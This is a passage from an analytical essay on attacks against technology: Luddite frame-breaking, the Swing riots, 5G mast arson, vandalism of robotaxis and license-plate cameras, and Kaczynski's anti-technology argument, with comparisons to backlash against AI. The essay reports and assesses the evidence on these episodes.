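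Randall thinks the Act, together with more troops, still changed the mood in the East Midlands. The Act cannot have done much of this by itself, because Roberts says the frame-breaking had died down in February, before the bill became law, although the threat of hanging may have helped. Parliament made transportation the penalty again in 1813 with a second *Frame Breaking Act*, then restored the death penalty in 1817 with *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames*.

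### Bargaining or despair

Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He was responding to historians who regarded it as pointless. One history published in 1950 had called Luddism a frenzied "industrial Jacquerie", after a French peasant revolt. A strike works only if production stops, and the knitters were scattered across dozens of villages, with no strike fund and no way to keep desperate neighbors from taking the work. Nobody could take over the work on a broken frame. Because the frames were mostly rented, the owner also lost capital as well as a few weeks' profit. On this view, the East Midlands Luddites had no particular objection to machines and broke whatever would hurt the employer most.

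E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, put more weight on politics. Griffin quotes him describing Luddism as a "crisis point", when the state was abandoning the laws that had protected working people and imposing a free market against their will and conscience. In Thompson's account, the Luddites were defending an older order in which the authorities owed the poor some protection. Malcolm Thomis considered machine breaking less purposeful, a frustrated reaction to the damage done by the Napoleonic Wars, and found no link between Luddism in the East Midlands and food riots, arson or other protest there.

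Roberts doubts that the movement was so narrow or so orderly. Nearly a quarter of the incidents he lists were not frame-breaking, and half of those were arson. Villagers had lived on a mix of knitting, common land and poor relief, all of which were shrinking. Unions mattered in the town of Nottingham, but Roberts finds little sign of them in the villages, where most of the attacks took place.

Events in the stocking trade fit Hobsbawm's account fairly well. The attacks eased when hosiers agreed to better prices in March 1811, and again after similar concessions that winter. They resumed when it became clear that many hosiers would ignore the agreements. This also shows the limits of bargaining through attacks, because the hosiers who gave way could not bind those who refused. It is harder to see what the croppers could have bargained for, since higher pay would have been little use once the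 shearing frame had taken their work. Thompson's explanation suits them better, because they had lost their legal protection in 1809. Even Hobsbawm accepted that riots could not stop industrial capitalism, though he thought they delayed some machines in some places.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Threshing means beating grain loose from its husks. Before threshing machines, this work provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine increased each worker's output about fivefold, and women and boys could help run it.

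Laborers had already broken some of these machines in eastern England in 1816 and 1822. Griffin dates the first attack of the Swing riots to August 24, 1830, in the Kent hamlet of Wingmore. The men had asked local farmers to stop using their machines and targeted those who refused. The court gave the first offenders four days in jail, although it could have transported them for seven years. Laborers elsewhere concluded that the men had been right. Letters signed "Swing" began to arrive at farms, and the demands grew to include higher wages, more poor relief and lower tithes. Some farmers also disliked the machines. Hobsbawm cites a magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire who reported that farmers were leaving theirs out for the crowds to break.

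Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The state's response was much harsher than the first court's. Griffin counts 1,976 cases, which led to 19 executions, 505 sentences of transportation and 644 prison sentences. He reports 227 death sentences at the special courts, while Caprettini and Voth give 252, but the great majority of the condemned were not hanged.

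Many accounts of the riots blame threshing machines, along with poverty, the loss of common land, a bad harvest and news of revolution in France. Caprettini and Voth tried to measure how much the machines contributed. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, such as notices of farm sales, and added the machines listed in agricultural surveys. They compared these with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6% of those with none.

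That gap does not prove that machines caused riots, because some third factor could have led to both. The gap could also understate the machines' effect, since farmers who expected trouble might have decided not to buy one.

To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil between parishes. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay therefore tended to have fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to how angry the laborers were. If those parishes also had fewer riots, and clay affected riots in no other way, the machines must account for the difference. Economists call a factor used like this an instrumental variable.

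With other parish characteristics held constant, a parish entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 6.4 extra riots per extra machine. Allowing for differences between regions raises the estimate to 6.6.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high to take literally. The data contain about 600 machines, which would imply 3,840 riots, more than occurred in total. The estimate is probably too high because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement for one. If the data include roughly one machine in nine, the effect of each machine would be closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 per parish.

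The method also depends on clay soil affecting riots only through threshing machines. Wheat farms might have differed from other farms in ways that made their workers more rebellious. But Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with heavy soil were similar to the rest in population density, poor relief, the share of people in farm work and, most importantly, the amount of unrest before 1830. These similarities make other explanations less likely, though they can't rule out differences that nobody measured.

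In the half of the parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between threshing machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the more distant half, presumably because laborers who lost their threshing work could find jobs in town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which laborers had once kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard these two results as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on smaller samples.

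Their study is better at explaining where people rioted than when. Griffin points out that farmers in West Sussex had been using threshing machines for nearly 40 years before anyone attacked the machines in 1830. Even among parishes with a machine, nearly three out of four had no recorded riot. An earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that new technology spread more slowly in the riot areas for decades afterward.

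### The comparison with AI

Voth told the American Economic Association that whether people lose their jobs to threshing machines or to robots, governments must support them or unrest becomes much more likely. That is reasonable advice, but his study did not directly test it. The study found less rioting where there was other work nearby, and it lacked the data to show whether discontent over poor relief had contributed.

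Caprettini and Voth's study also gives reasons for caution about the comparison. They observed in 2020 that recent automation had been fairly gradual, had affected small groups such as telephone operators, and had often created skilled jobs. Threshing, by contrast, was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the machines created no skilled jobs to replace it. If AI halved the income of a region's largest occupation within a few years and there was no other work nearby, the experience of 1830 would be a good reason to expect trouble. Job losses spread thinly over many occupations and cities would be more like those of the telephone operators.

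The complaint about quality applies more easily to AI. Gavin Mueller, a media scholar, told National Geographic that the Luddites took pride in their work and criticized the poor goods that the new technologies produced. An illustrator who says that AI pictures are shoddy and that customers will stop paying for good ones is in much the same position as a knitter who complained about cut-up stockings, and neither has to oppose machines in general.

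Other parts of the comparison fail. The Luddites could not lawfully bargain through a union, and few of them could vote, whereas workers in today's democracies can do both. The Luddites also had leverage that is now rare, because a hosier's frames stood in the knitters' villages and breaking them hurt the man who set their pay. An illustrator who damaged a data center would mostly hurt strangers, and the company could probably move the work to another site.

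The Luddites also had the support of their communities, and they made demands that an employer could meet. Recent attackers have mostly been individuals or small cells, and it is often unclear what anyone could have offered them. Neither of the April 2026 attacks appears to have been about a lost job.

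## False beliefs: the attacks on 5G masts

In the spring of 2020, people in Britain and several other countries set fire to mobile phone masts. The few attackers who explained themselves believed that 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, caused COVID-19 or helped it spread. 5G carries data by radio waves, which cannot create or transmit a virus. These attackers feared a harm that did not exist, unlike the Luddites and the farm laborers of 1830, who really were losing work to machines.

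### From an old fear to arson in ten weeks

People worried about radiation from phones and masts long before the pandemic. By 2019 a network of activists was organizing protests against 5G, and a Swiss video channel had released more than 50 videos about its supposed dangers.

*COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* (Langguth, Filkuková and colleagues, 2022) describes a search of a huge archive of Twitter posts for the first to connect 5G with the new virus. The earliest, from January 21, 2020, said that China had 5G and that wireless radiation suppresses the immune system. Hardly anyone responded. *‘Corona? 5G? or both?’* (Bruns, Harrington and Hurcombe, 2020) identifies a French blog post from the day before that linked the Wuhan outbreak to the rollout of 5G there. It circulated on Facebook pages and groups with about 65,000 followers. A week later, a German article reached pages with 665,000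 followers, and an English one reached pages with 1.1 million.

Of the first 37 Twitter accounts to link 5G to the pandemic, 27 had already voiced opposition to 5G and to vaccines. Versions of the claim contradicted each other. In one, radiation weakened the immune system and made a harmless virus dangerous. In another, 5G was killing people directly and the pandemic was a cover story. Langguth and colleagues think these contradictions helped the idea spread, since a person could believe any version and still conclude that the masts had to come down.

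Until late March the audience was fairly small. Then governments in Europe imposed lockdowns, and on March 28 a video appeared on YouTube in which a man claimed to have run Vodafone's largest business unit. *The Guardian* later identified him as a pastor who had worked in sales at the company for less than a year. YouTube deleted the video on April 2, but other people reuploaded it. The ten most popular 5G coronavirus videos posted in March had more than 5.8 million views, according to a press report in a US congressional hearing record (2023).

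Celebrities spread the claim to people who would not have looked for it. Mobile UK (2021), the trade body for British mobile operators, named the boxer Amir Khan and the actor Letitia Wright among those who had supported or shared such stories. It had also heard of someone with 1.9 million followers who posted about the theory by accident.

Daily tweets mentioning 5G and the virus quadrupled between March 25 and April 2, and the wave of arson began immediately afterward. Even so, Langguth and colleagues doubt that anyone watching Twitter could have predicted the attacks. The tweets peaked on April 4, after the first attacks, and newspapers had barely covered the theory until masts started burning.

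### How many masts

Reported totals for Britain vary widely, mainly because the counts ended on different days. ISPreview's *39 BT Engineers Assaulted by “Mindless Idiot” 5G Conspiracy Theorists* (2020) gave 33 masts on April 14. The next day ISPreview added 20 suspected attacks over the Easter weekend, which would make 53. Trusted Reviews had 59 on April 21. Langguth and colleagues cite 77 by May 7 and 121 by July 2. The often-quoted figure of about 90, from The Canary's *Around 90 mast attacks recorded during coronavirus lockdown* (2020), dates from May 26. Mobile UK counted 133 arson attacks on masts and other equipment from April to August.

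The totals also differ a little in what they include. The operator EE, for example, reported 22 successful attacks and four failed ones, so its total could be 22 or 26. The motive for most of the fires is unknown because the police never identified most of the people who set them.

Many of the attacked masts did not carry 5G. Vodafone told Trusted Reviews that only five of its 24 damaged masts did. One attack hit a mast that served the Nightingale hospital in Birmingham, a temporary hospital for COVID-19 patients. Damage to a mast could also stop people nearby from calling an ambulance.

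Attackers could reach staff more easily than the companies' managers. By mid-April, 39 engineers at BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, had reported verbal or physical assaults, including death threats. Openreach, which maintains BT's lines and does not work directly on 5G, recorded more than 60 incidents in six weeks, more than in the whole of the previous year, according to ITPro's *Have coronavirus conspiracies damaged the rollout of UK 5G?* The company gave its engineers a code word to call for help. Across the industry, Mobile UK counted over 300 cases of abuse between April and August, though Langguth and colleagues describe most of the incidents reported by July as minor.

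### Prosecutions and the spread abroad

Michael Whitty, a 47-year-old from Kirkby, near Liverpool, was sentenced to three years in prison on June 8, 2020, after pleading guilty to arson. He had burned the equipment box of a 4G mast that he believed carried 5G, Data Center Dynamics reported. According to Mobile News, police found searches about 5G and pictures of other masts on his phone, and his attack was one of 13 such attacks on Merseyside. His lawyer called what he did "wrong and disproportionate".

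The belief outlasted the first wave and became linked to new fears. In 2023 a jury convicted Christine Grayson of conspiring to destroy 5G masts, which she linked with the COVID-19 vaccine, according to The Independent's *Anti-vaccine conspiracy theorist guilty of plotting to destroy 5G masts*. She was sentenced to 12 months. The jury cleared her co-defendant, Darren Reynolds, of that plot but convicted him of terrorism offenses, for which he received 12 years, Counter Terrorism Policing reported. In September 2025 the PSNI, Northern Ireland's police service, arrested a 45-year-old man on suspicion of 26 counts of arson over fires at 5G masts in Belfast. The police gave no motive, so those fires may be unrelated to beliefs about 5G.

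Outside Britain, the Netherlands had the most fires. In June 2020 the government told parliament that police had registered 29 arson attacks (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2020). At least one fire may have affected calls to the emergency number. The government thought conspiracy theorists might have incited some of the violence, but it also suggested boredom and frustration among people stuck at home as causes. It knew of no attack on a 5G antenna, although NL Times' *Unlikely 29 telecom mast arsons were a coordinated attack* (2020) reported that one fire had disabled a 5G mast. Dutch prosecutors saw no sign that the suspects were connected and would not confirm a 5G motive.

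The NZ Herald reported a count of 18 fires in New Zealand, and Langguth and colleagues list others in Ireland, Cyprus, Canada and South Africa. In June 2020, villagers in Peru seized eight technicians and said they did so because 5G was dangerous.

Lubrano treats attacks on 5G as evidence that anti-technology violence also attracts the far right. That may be true of some attackers, but Langguth and colleagues concluded that opponents of 5G, rather than the political right, dominated the early online discussion. Whitty had no reported link to any movement.

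### Belief, anger and support for violence

In *Pylons ablaze*, Jolley and Paterson (2020) studied why believing the theory might lead someone to support the arson. On April 10, 2020, when the attacks were at their height, they surveyed 601 people in Britain through a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated statements about 5G and COVID-19 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), then answered 15 questions about how angry they felt at that moment. Next they read a short news report about mast fires and rated how justified the fires were and how likely they were to do the same. They also answered questions about paranoia, the belief that other people intend to harm them personally.

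Hardly anyone approved of the fires. The average rating was 1.72 out of 7 for whether they were justified and 1.23 for willingness to take part. But people who believed the theory more strongly tended to see the fires as more justified, with a correlation of 0.53 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Jolley and Paterson proposed that belief makes people angry and that anger makes them favor violence. They tested this with mediation analysis, which divides the link between belief and support for violence into a part that runs through anger and a part that does not. Each extra point of belief went with 0.44 extra points of approval for the fires. Only 0.01 of that ran through anger, and the margin of error for this part only just excluded zero. The link through anger was somewhat stronger among the most paranoid participants, but still tiny. Jolley and Paterson acknowledge that the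 effects are small but still write that anger explains the relationship, although it accounts for only about 2% of it in their own figures.

The researchers might have found more if they had asked about anger at the phone companies or the government. They asked about anger in general, and in the third week of a lockdown people had plenty of other reasons to be angry.

Even a larger figure for anger would not have shown whether belief, anger or approval of the fires came first, because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, as in the Latin American survey on vigilantism. People already furious about the lockdown might have welcomed a theory that gave them someone to blame. People who enjoyed seeing masts burn might have adopted the theory as an excuse. Distrust of the authorities might also have produced all three. Mediation analysis can't show which explanation is right, because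 the researcher chooses the order of events beforehand and the calculation assumes that order.

They found almost no correlation between belief in the 5G theory and approval of violence in general (0.03), which counts against the idea that believers were just more violent people. Whatever connected the belief with the fires seems to have been specific to the masts. To learn more, researchers would have to question the same people several times, or show the theory to some participants and not to others.

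Surveys about 5G measure opinions, which are far more common than attacks. In a British survey from May 2020 that Langguth and colleagues cite, 1.8% of respondents agreed completely that 5G caused the coronavirus. Critics objected that the survey offered four ways to agree and only one to disagree. A more balanced Norwegian survey found that 0.7% fully agreed with a similar statement. At either rate, Britain's roughly 53 million adults would include several hundred thousand firm believers, compared with 133 arson attacks.

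### What ended the wave

YouTube banned videos linking 5G to the virus on April 5. Facebook told Press Gazette that it was removing claims that could lead to physical harm. On April 22, Twitter banned calls to attack 5G equipment. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published a denial of the link on April 7 and a longer one, *Clearing up the myths around 5G and the coronavirus* (2020), on April 17.

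Ofcom also acted against two broadcasters. On April 20 Ofcom (2020) found that the local channel London Live had broken its rules by airing an 80-minute interview with the conspiracy theorist David Icke. The interview cast doubt on official health advice but, as Ofcom noted, did not mention 5G. Icke had made his claims about 5G in a separate interview, which YouTube removed. London Live had to broadcast a summary of the ruling, and in June a panel decided against any further penalty. Eamonn Holmes, a presenter on ITV's *This Morning*, made remarks about 5G that Ofcom called ambiguous and ill-judged. Ofcom gave ITV guidance but did not sanction it.

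The running totals give a rough indication of whether any of these measures worked. If the 20 Easter attacks were in addition to the earlier 33, Britain had about three and a half attacks a day in the first half of April and about one a day in the following week. The rate stayed near one a day until early July, then fell to one every five days for the rest of the summer.

The big drop came about a week after the first removals and denials, which may have contributed. But Ofcom's rulings and Twitter's ban came too late to have caused it. Whitty's sentence came later still. It may have deterred some people that summer, but the attacks continued at much the same rate through June. In the Netherlands the fires also became rarer after May. By then police had arrested only three suspects, for two of the 29 fires, according to NL Times' *5G arson* (2020), though mast owners were hiring extra guards.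 Perhaps the attacks declined in both countries because lockdowns eased and people had other things to do, but no one has a comparison that would establish the cause.

Langguth and colleagues judge that removing videos was not particularly successful, because copies survived on smaller sites and people on Twitter posted links to them. They would prefer platforms to stop recommending such material and authorities to pursue those who profit from it. Their example is a British company that sold a USB stick for about $350 as protection from radiation, until trading standards officers began to target it in late May. Stopping a fraud seems sensible, but one company is little evidence that this prevents arson.

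Bruns and colleagues suggest that denials may even have encouraged some believers, because people who already suspected a cover-up could treat each official statement as more proof of one. They did not test this, and a denial can also help people who have not made up their minds. In an Ofcom survey covered by BBC News in April 2020, the share who found it hard to tell what was true about the virus fell from 40% to 32% over the first weeks of lockdown. About a quarter of respondents had come across the 5G theory, and most of them presumably never believed it.

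### Why correction is not enough for AI

Officials could truthfully tell frightened people that 5G did not cause COVID-19, and there was no injury from 5G to remedy. The British students who protested against the A-level grading algorithm in the summer of 2020, however, had been harmed. Many had received lower grades than their teachers predicted, and correcting false beliefs would not have restored any university places they had lost.

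Many complaints about AI are of that second kind, and the accountability gap can make it hard to tell who should provide the remedy. The fear of human extinction fits neither kind, because experts disagree about it and nobody can refute it as they could the claim about 5G.

False rumors about AI also circulate, and officials should correct them. If people wrongly believe that a data center has poisoned their water, the council can publish test results. People will be less likely to believe the council if it refuses to say who is paying for the center's electricity. Lubrano warns against treating critics of technology as deluded technophobes. The 5G case makes this mistake easy because those critics were wrong, but people who suspect a cover-up are right when a company denies harm that its AI system has caused.

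## Machines imposed on public streets: driverless cars and cameras

Driverless cars and license-plate cameras bring AI to people who never chose to use it. Companies and public agencies put these machines on public streets, usually with little say from residents, and leave them unguarded. This makes the machines much easier to reach than a chief executive. Drunks and rioters can attack them as easily as people with a grievance can, so the number of damaged machines is a poor measure of how many people object to them.

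### Attacks on driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began testing self-driving vans in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017, each with an employee as a backup driver. By January 2019 police had counted at least 21 attacks, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019), though Waymo called them "extremely rare". The true number may be higher, because the drivers usually contacted a company dispatcher before the police, according to CarAdvice's *Arizonans attack self-driving Waymo vans at least 21 times*.

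The attackers gave different reasons. A man who waved a revolver at a van and its driver told police that he despised driverless cars, and mentioned a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber in nearby Tempe in March 2018. He received a year of supervised probation, Phoenix New Times reported. Police warned another man after several reports that the driver of his Jeep had tried to run vans off the road. He objected to living on a test site. "There are other places they can test," he said in a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda. A third man, heavily drunk, stood in front of a van and told an officer he was sick of the vans driving in his neighborhood, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In each case the person most at risk was the backup driver, who, like the residents, had not chosen Chandler as a test site.

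By 2023 Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, were running cars with nobody inside in San Francisco. An anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began immobilizing them by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The group did this dozens of times over a few months to protest the city's use as a testing ground, according to an NPR report carried by LAist. It also said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and spied on people. In KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), a member said they wanted regulators to listen to the people affected.

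Waymo called the cone protests vandalism, but the cones didn't damage the cars, so the protests were sabotage only in the loose sense of thwarting someone's plans. They don't quite fit civil disobedience either, because the activists hid their names and weren't sure they were breaking the law. The practical effect was small. The activists told Mission Local that company staff could reach a stranded car within ten minutes, and Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet.

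On February 10, 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo car and set it on fire during Lunar New Year celebrations. Fortune (2024) mentioned the attack alongside the cone protests and a serious Cruise crash the previous October, but nobody has shown that the crowd had either in mind. No group made a demand. The car had driven into a crowded street where people were already setting off fireworks.

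In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people burned at least five Waymo cars downtown, and the company suspended its service there. People also painted slogans against the immigration authorities on some of the cars. The cameras may have made the cars a target, since police can seek the footage as evidence. But the cars were also expensive, empty and easy to stop, and other protesters may have just wanted to set something on fire.

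The attacks reported in 2026 are mostly smaller, and few of the people involved have explained themselves. In July, Los Angeles police arrested a man over what *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) describes as a rampage against a Waymo. Denver police believe one man has egged Waymos about 30 times since the service began there in September, and they aren't sure they can charge him with a crime (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*).

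An attack on a driverless car can endanger the people inside. In July 2022 a man in Tempe jumped onto a Waymo and broke its windshield, injuring the backup driver, as InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California* reported. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a passenger left helpless while vandals attacked the car. With no driver to pull away, a passenger may be stuck until the vandals leave or help arrives.

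Some burned cars were not attacked. An empty Waymo caught fire in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, after driving through lit fireworks (Maxwell, 2026, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*). Fears about safety have some basis. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Stumpf puts the fleet's total at more than 270 million driverless miles, so the cars can make many mistakes even if they are safer than human drivers.

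### Who could refuse the cars in California

San Francisco's government could not refuse the cars because California gives that power to two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission, whose members the governor appoints, decides whether it may carry paying passengers.

In 2023 Waymo and Cruise asked the commission to let them charge fares throughout the city at any hour. The city's transport officials and fire department objected. City officials had counted 90 incidents involving the two companies' cars between January and June, according to TechSpot (2023). Safe Street Rebel timed a week of cone protests to a vote due on July 13. The commission postponed the vote, then approved the expansion on August 10 by three to one.

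San Francisco was a stronger case of institutional closure than the rezoning in Indianapolis. Opponents in both places got a hearing and lost, but in San Francisco the city's elected officials were among the opponents and had no vote. A resident told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that companies kept trying things out in the city "with very little input from anyone who lives here".

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. City officials had no power to suspend the permits, although Fortune credited them with doing so.

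The suspension is good evidence that regulators were acting. The DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet in August, after a collision with a fire truck, and took the company's driverless cars off the road in October. A cone stopped a car only until someone removed it, but after the suspension Cruise did not reopen its robotaxi service in San Francisco, and General Motors gave up on the business in December 2024.

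But the activists were right that the state had approved the expansion less than two months before the crash, despite serious local warnings. The DMV removed the cars only after one had badly injured someone. California had a regulator willing to act on evidence of harm, but residents had, and still largely have, no way to refuse the risk beforehand. A 2024 bill to give cities some control over driverless cars failed in the state legislature, and when Waymos worsened the traffic jams on July 4, 2026, San Francisco's mayor had to take the matter to the state, Barmann reports.

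None of this explains the fire in Chinatown very well. Cruise had been off the streets for more than three months by then, and the crowd burned a competitor's car.

### Speed cameras in France and clean-air cameras in London

People have attacked roadside cameras far more often than driverless cars. In France, these attacks surged during the yellow vest protests, which began in November 2018 over a fuel tax. Drivers were already angry that the government had cut the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 kilometers an hour in July 2018. In January 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that people had damaged, disabled or destroyed about 60% of the country's fixed speed cameras.

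About seven in ten French people told pollsters in December 2018 that they supported the yellow vests, while a larger majority opposed violence. The government condemned the attacks on speed cameras as a danger to life and repaired the cameras, but it also dropped the planned rise in fuel tax and later let local authorities restore the speed limit of 90 kilometers per hour. It made these concessions to a mass movement with many demands, so they can't be credited to the attacks on cameras.

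In London the cameras enforced the Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges drivers of older, more polluting vehicles £12.50 a day. Mayor Sadiq Khan extended it to all of outer London in August 2023. Police recorded nearly 1,000 cases of camera theft or damage between April and October that year. The charge was expensive for people who needed an old van for work. Almost 60% of respondents to the mayor's consultation opposed the expansion, although they were not a representative sample.

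Opponents in London used legal routes to fight the expansion. Five councils challenged it in the High Court and lost. Khan's main rival for mayor promised to abolish it and lost the election in May 2024. People who kept attacking the cameras after that were resisting a decision that a court and the voters had let stand.

In both countries the cameras cost drivers money, and many of the attackers may have had no objection to surveillance as such.

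### License-plate readers in the United States

License-plate readers in the United States photograph every passing vehicle and use AI to record its plate, make and other features, so that police can search later for where it has been. Most aren't used to issue fines. The largest supplier is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that had over 120,000 cameras in the country by August 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Police in one town can search images from many others.

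Early in 2026, SlashGear's *Why People Keep Attacking & Vandalizing These Specific Traffic Cameras* named five states with reports of vandalism. By August, an NPR review of local news had found vandalism in at least 36 states, according to Anderson's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). Part of that rise may come from reporters paying more attention, but the damage was clearly widespread. Whittaker's *Vigilantism comes for Flock* (2026) reports that people were cutting cameras down almost daily, though the losses were tiny compared with the size of the network. In Winona, Minnesota, thieves took all eight of the city's license plate readers.

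The surveillance that these attackers fear is real, unlike the harm that people blamed on 5G. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Americans are destroying license-plate cameras as surveillance backlash grows* (2026), a Washington Post investigation found that at least 50 police officers had faced charges or accusations from authorities of misusing license-plate readers, in some cases to stalk former partners. Immigration officers searched Flock's data through local police. Illinois auditors found that the company had broken state law by giving a federal border agency access to the state's data, according to a memo from the City of Berkeley (2026).

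Flock sometimes installed or reactivated cameras without its customers' knowledge. Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed its 16 readers in October 2025, but Flock's technicians put up two more in November without the city's knowledge, according to the City of Cambridge (2025). The Berkeley memo describes a camera in Eugene, Oregon, that the company switched back on after the police had ordered it shut down. The police learned this from a member of the public.

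Some of the damage fits the definition of vigilantism better than most attacks on technology do. Many opponents believe that the cameras violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, so a person who destroys one may think they are enforcing the Constitution against the police. Adam Heimerman, an independent candidate for Congress in Tennessee, is accused of shooting four cameras in July 2026, one near a church with worshippers inside. He would not discuss the case with the Post, but said that people act this way when "they no longer feel like they're being heard".

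The vandals have some public sympathy. Heimerman's supporters have raised more than $13,000 for his defense. When police in West Virginia arrested a 20-year-old, Facebook users invented joke alibis for him. Whittaker reports that in at least one case a grand jury refused to charge an accused man. The Luddites' neighbors similarly protected them, though at much greater risk. Police in Florida, meanwhile, put up a fake camera and charged a man with three felonies for destroying it, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

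Many Americans oppose license plate cameras, though they need not sympathize with people who break them. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* reports that a YouGov survey of 20,000 people for the Washington Post found 46% against the cameras and 38% in favor, a reversal from 2025. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* found 54.4% opposed and 34.6% in favor among 1,435 adults. Yet nearly 60% of the same respondents would keep existing programs, according to Police1's *Survey*. Support varied greatly by purpose, with 88.3% accepting the use of the cameras to find missing children but only 17.7% accepting their use to monitor protests. Over half said they would be more supportive if their police adopted safeguards such as independent audits. Many opponents seem willing to accept the cameras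 if their use is governed by enforceable rules.

### Contracts that councils cancelled

Opponents of the cameras were also winning by lawful means. Thousands of people went to council meetings, marches and information sessions, and some stood beside cameras holding signs in front of the lens. Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot. The group's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions. The Institute for Justice's *New Database Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader Contracts* (2026) leaves out pauses and changes of supplier, and it listed 137 local governments on August 28.

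State governments acted too. On August 28, Texas stopped its agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and three days later Florida barred all plate readers from state highways, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Both governors are Republicans, while many of the cities that cancelled earlier lean Democratic. Flock made misuse detection mandatory and cut the default time for keeping data from 30 days to seven.

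These victories have been limited. The 214 cancellations equal about 4% of the more than 5,000 communities that Flock says use its products, and a company spokesperson said that new city contracts in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one, according to TechSpot. Denver replaced Flock with another supplier, Axon, under stricter data rules. San Jose kept its cameras but tightened the rules in March 2026, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).

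Vandalism may have influenced a few of the cancellations. *Josephine County drops Flock cameras over privacy concerns* (Battaglia, 2026) reports that the sheriff of the Oregon county gave up 10 license plate readers after residents objected and someone damaged several of them. Elsewhere the stated reasons were different. Mountain View, California, cancelled in February 2026, before the summer's wave of attacks, because outside agencies had searched its data without permission, according to *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (Palo Alto Daily Post, 2026). The attacks, the cancellations and the news of police misuse all peaked in August, which makes their effects hard to separate.

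San Diego shows how quickly a council that seems unmoved by objections can reverse a decision. In December 2025 the city's council voted five to three to keep using the cameras, with opponents filling the gallery, Times of San Diego (2025) reported. That same month the police signed a contract for another Flock product without the city's usual public review, which they said did not apply, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Residents could reasonably have concluded that the city was ignoring them, but eleven months later the council voted unanimously to shut the cameras off, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026).

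## Organized campaigns against technology

Some attackers believe that modern technology forms a single system that no reform can fix. Someone who cuts down a license-plate reader may be satisfied once the town cancels its contract, but a concession like that would not satisfy these attackers. Since the late 1970s, a few people who hold this belief or a similar one have kept up campaigns for years at a time. They chose their targets to fit a theory, and most published explanations.

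### One system that nobody can reform

Lubrano calls the system the "megamachine", a term that the American historian Lewis Mumford popularized in the 1960s. On this view, power stations, laboratories, computers and the people who run them are parts of one machine that serves the economic and political order that produced it, so better laws or kinder owners would not change what it does.

Kaczynski gave the best-known argument for this view in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, his 35,000-word manifesto of 1995. He starts from the fact that technologies depend on each other. Modern medicine needs chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy, so people can't keep the medicine and discard the rest. He then argues that a new technology looks like a gain in freedom when it arrives and later becomes compulsory. The first motorists could drive or walk as they pleased, but cities spread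 out until most people had to drive. He also argues that any limit on technology will eventually fail, because each new device is tempting on its own. He concludes that only the collapse of the whole system would restore freedom, and accepts that many people might die in it.

Limits on a technology can succeed even though technologies depend on each other. Governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry survived. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Kaczynski could reply that the system kept growing anyway, but if he counts only its collapse as real reform, no evidence could refute his claim.

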